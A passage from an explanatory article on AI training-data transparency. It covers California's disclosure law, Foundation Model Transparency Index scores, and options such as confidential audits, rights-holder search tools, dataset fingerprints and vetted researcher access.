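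The law also sets no penalty of its own. Popular AI reports that legislators expected the state to enforce it through California's general law against unfair business practices. An illustrator who thinks a summary is inadequate can complain to the attorney general, but the law doesn't entitle her to an answer about her drawing.

### What companies disclose by choice

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT produce the Foundation Model Transparency Index, the best overall measure of disclosure. Wan and colleagues published the latest edition in December 2025. They drew up 100 indicators, each describing what counts as adequate disclosure, and gave a company one point for each it met. Twenty of the indicators concern data. Twelve of these cover how the company acquired the data, including its top five sources of licensed data, three cover how it processed the data, and five cover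 properties such as size and language.

| Company or group | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|
| IBM | 95 |
| Average of all 13 companies | 41 |
| DeepSeek | 32 |
| Alibaba | 26 |
| xAI | 14 |
| Midjourney | 14 |

The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. It fell in 2025 partly because that year's edition changed the indicators and raised the standard for several. But some companies also stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before, and only 30 percent of the companies the researchers contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74 percent in 2024.

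Training data was among the weakest subjects in Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Companies tended to score poorly on how they acquired data and on what it contained, as they had in earlier years. Publishing weights didn't fix this, as DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba all release open-weight models and averaged only 30. Meta's score fell by 29 points in a year, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the company published no technical report for Llama 4.

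The index counts disclosures without testing whether they are true, so a high score is only the first step toward making a developer answerable. A low score can still embarrass a company. The five leading US companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, all scored near the middle, and Wan and colleagues suspect that these companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top.

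Customers may be a stronger influence. The four companies that sell mainly to other businesses got about five times as many points as the rest for disclosing what went into their models, including data, labour and computing power. A bank that buys a model can insist on knowing whether it might be sued over the training data, and can buy from IBM instead if the answer is unsatisfactory. Someone who uses a free chatbot has no such leverage. Four companies are too few to prove that customers caused the difference, but the explanation is plausible, and it suggests that developers can disclose much more than most do without ruining their business.

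### Alternatives to publication

Some data should stay private, and the summaries published so far are too vague to reveal problems like those in Books3 or LAION-5B. Developers could instead let certain people examine the data itself.

| Arrangement | What it could find | What it couldn't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential audit | Pirated books, abuse images or test questions, if the auditor knows to look for them | The evidence behind the verdict, or any files the developer kept from the auditor |
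| Search tool for rights-holders | Whether a particular book, picture or website is in the data | Faults in material that nobody searches for, or copies that the index missed |
| Access for vetted researchers | Patterns that nobody had suspected | Anything outside the approved project, or whether critics without access would agree |

An auditor could have found the worst material in LAION-5B, the abuse images, and had it removed. Thiel's method relies on services that work equally well on a private dataset, and the public doesn't need to see the images to benefit from their removal. An auditor could also compare a developer's files with LibGen's catalogue in an afternoon.

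When auditors depend on a developer's computers, it is hard to know whether they saw everything, even if a judge is supervising. In the New York litigation, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers search its training data on computers that it controlled. In November 2024 the lawyers told the court that OpenAI's engineers had erased some of their search results. OpenAI recovered much of the material and blamed a change that the newspapers had requested. The lawyers said they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate, but they had to repeat a good deal of work.

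It would help if the developer published a fingerprint of its dataset before training, which is a short code that a standard program computes from the files. An auditor could later run the same program on the dataset, and the code would no longer match if the developer had altered or deleted even one file. A match wouldn't prove that the developer had trained on nothing else. Dami Choi and two colleagues proposed a further check in 2023, in which the auditor repeats parts of the training and sees whether the results agree with saved copies of the model. That would require a lot of computing power for a large model, and the developer would have to trust the auditor with its most valuable secrets.

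A search tool suits creators better than an audit, because most of them want to know about their own work. Artists have been able to search LAION-5B through a website called Have I Been Trained?, and authors could search Books3 through The Atlantic. Outsiders built both tools from open data. For a closed dataset, the developer would have to run the search, and a false "no" would be hard to detect unless an auditor tested the tool with works known to be in the data.

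Developers have resisted disclosure requirements. In December 2025 an OpenAI representative told California legislators that they shouldn't require companies to tell copyright owners whether their works are in a training dataset, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025). He pointed to the company's growing cooperation with news organizations. But most illustrators, unlike publishers with contracts, have no way to find out whether their works are in a dataset.

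Individuals have had no more success with privacy law. In 2024, researchers working with the UCLA Institute for Technology, Law & Policy (2024) asked OpenAI, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies for the personal data that Californians are entitled to see, including any in training datasets. NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA* reports that none of the replies addressed the question about training data. The companies may have thought the law didn't cover training data. The researchers asked the state's privacy agency to make clear that it does.

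Vetted researchers could find faults that an audit checklist or a search box would miss. EU law already gives approved researchers access to some data from the largest online platforms to study risks to society, and lawmakers could do the same for training data. A researcher might discover that a medical chatbot learned about childhood asthma almost entirely from notes on adults, a problem no parent would know to search for.

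The weakness of vetting is that somebody has to choose the researchers. Birhane and Thiel worked at universities and would probably have qualified. Reisner was a journalist looking for pirated books, and Human Rights Watch is a campaign group, so a developer would have had a strong incentive to turn them away. If a regulator chose instead, it could admit such people under rules that protect privacy. It would also have to let them publish their findings without the developer's approval, because researchers can't hold a developer answerable for faults they need its permission to report.
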